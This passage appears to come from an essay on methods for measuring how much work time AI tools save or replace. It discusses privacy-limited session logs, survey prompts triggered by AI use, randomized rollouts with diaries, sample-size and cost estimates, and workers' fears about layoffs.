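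Privacy limits how much of the logs researchers can see. The analyst can agree to share a conversation, but it may contain an employer's sales figures or a customer's name. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes how other collections of coding sessions deal with this. One, TraceLab, removes the prompts and the agent's output before releasing its data, which protects people but makes it hard to tell what the task was. SWE-chat keeps full logs, but developers have to install a recording tool, so it covers only a few hundred projects and overrepresents successful sessions.

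As a compromise, the AI company could label each session and give researchers only the label and the time. These records would still show when someone works and takes breaks, so their employer shouldn't have access to them. Asking for permission also affects who takes part, since people who hide their AI use at work will probably refuse and people who are proud of it may be especially willing.

### Prompts triggered by AI use

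Dscout's software already sends people questions when they arrive at an AI website. To study substitution, researchers could instead send a prompt shortly after a person finishes using AI, with two questions:

- How many minutes did you spend on this, including checking and correcting?
- Who would have done it without AI: you, a coworker, a contractor or nobody?

The analyst would answer "a contractor" for the data cleaning and "me" for the report. These answers would still be guesses about what would have happened without AI, but the task would be fresh in the analyst's mind. When an agent does the task, the prompt should come after the analyst has had time to check the result. Otherwise, the answer will leave out most of the human work.

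Someone who uses AI 30 times a day can't answer 30 survey prompts. If the survey software picks three of those uses at random, each answer can represent ten uses. Random prompts at other times would cover the tasks people do without AI. The software needs to detect only that someone has opened an AI tool, so it can work without collecting any text. But it would miss meeting notes that AI generates automatically, and many employers won't allow outside software on work computers.

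### Diaries before and after a rollout

Linked logs and triggered prompts still don't show what similar workers do without AI. To find out, an employer could introduce an agent to its teams in random order over a year and have every worker keep a task diary for one week every few months. These diaries would follow the same workers over time, whereas each person will answer the AI questions planned for the federal time-use survey only once.

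Suppose that in the teams that get the agent first, the time per report falls from ten hours to four. In the teams still waiting, it falls from ten to nine because the company has bought a better sales database. The agent therefore saves five hours per report, not six. Researchers would also have to count the reports, ask managers to judge their quality without knowing which teams had the agent, and add up the hours that contractors and others spend on them.

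Some studies have already used parts of this design. The Copilot experiment combined random assignment with automatic records. Butler and colleagues combined random assignment with a diary, though the diary mainly recorded developers' opinions and habits. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) combines usage records from Claude Code with measures of output from GitHub, so it covers how much people produce but not how many hours they work.

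A full study would be expensive. Suppose the change in hours per report typically differs between workers by four hours. To detect an average effect of one hour with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 250 workers with the agent and 250 without. They would need more if whole teams got the agent at once, because people on the same team tend to change together. Four weeks of diaries, at 15 minutes a workday, would take the 500 workers a total of 2,500 hours. At $40 an hour, that is $100,000 before paying anyone to code the tasks or analyze the results.

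The comparison also ends when the last team gets the agent. A year may be enough to see whether reports take less time, but not whether the company hires fewer analysts. If people in the waiting teams use other chatbots, the study will underestimate AI's effect.

Workers may also worry about what their employer will do with the results. An analyst who suspects the diaries will help decide whom to lay off has good reason to report that everything still takes ten hours. An outside research group should therefore hold the diaries and give the company only totals for groups large enough to hide any one person's answers, which a total for just three analysts might not do.
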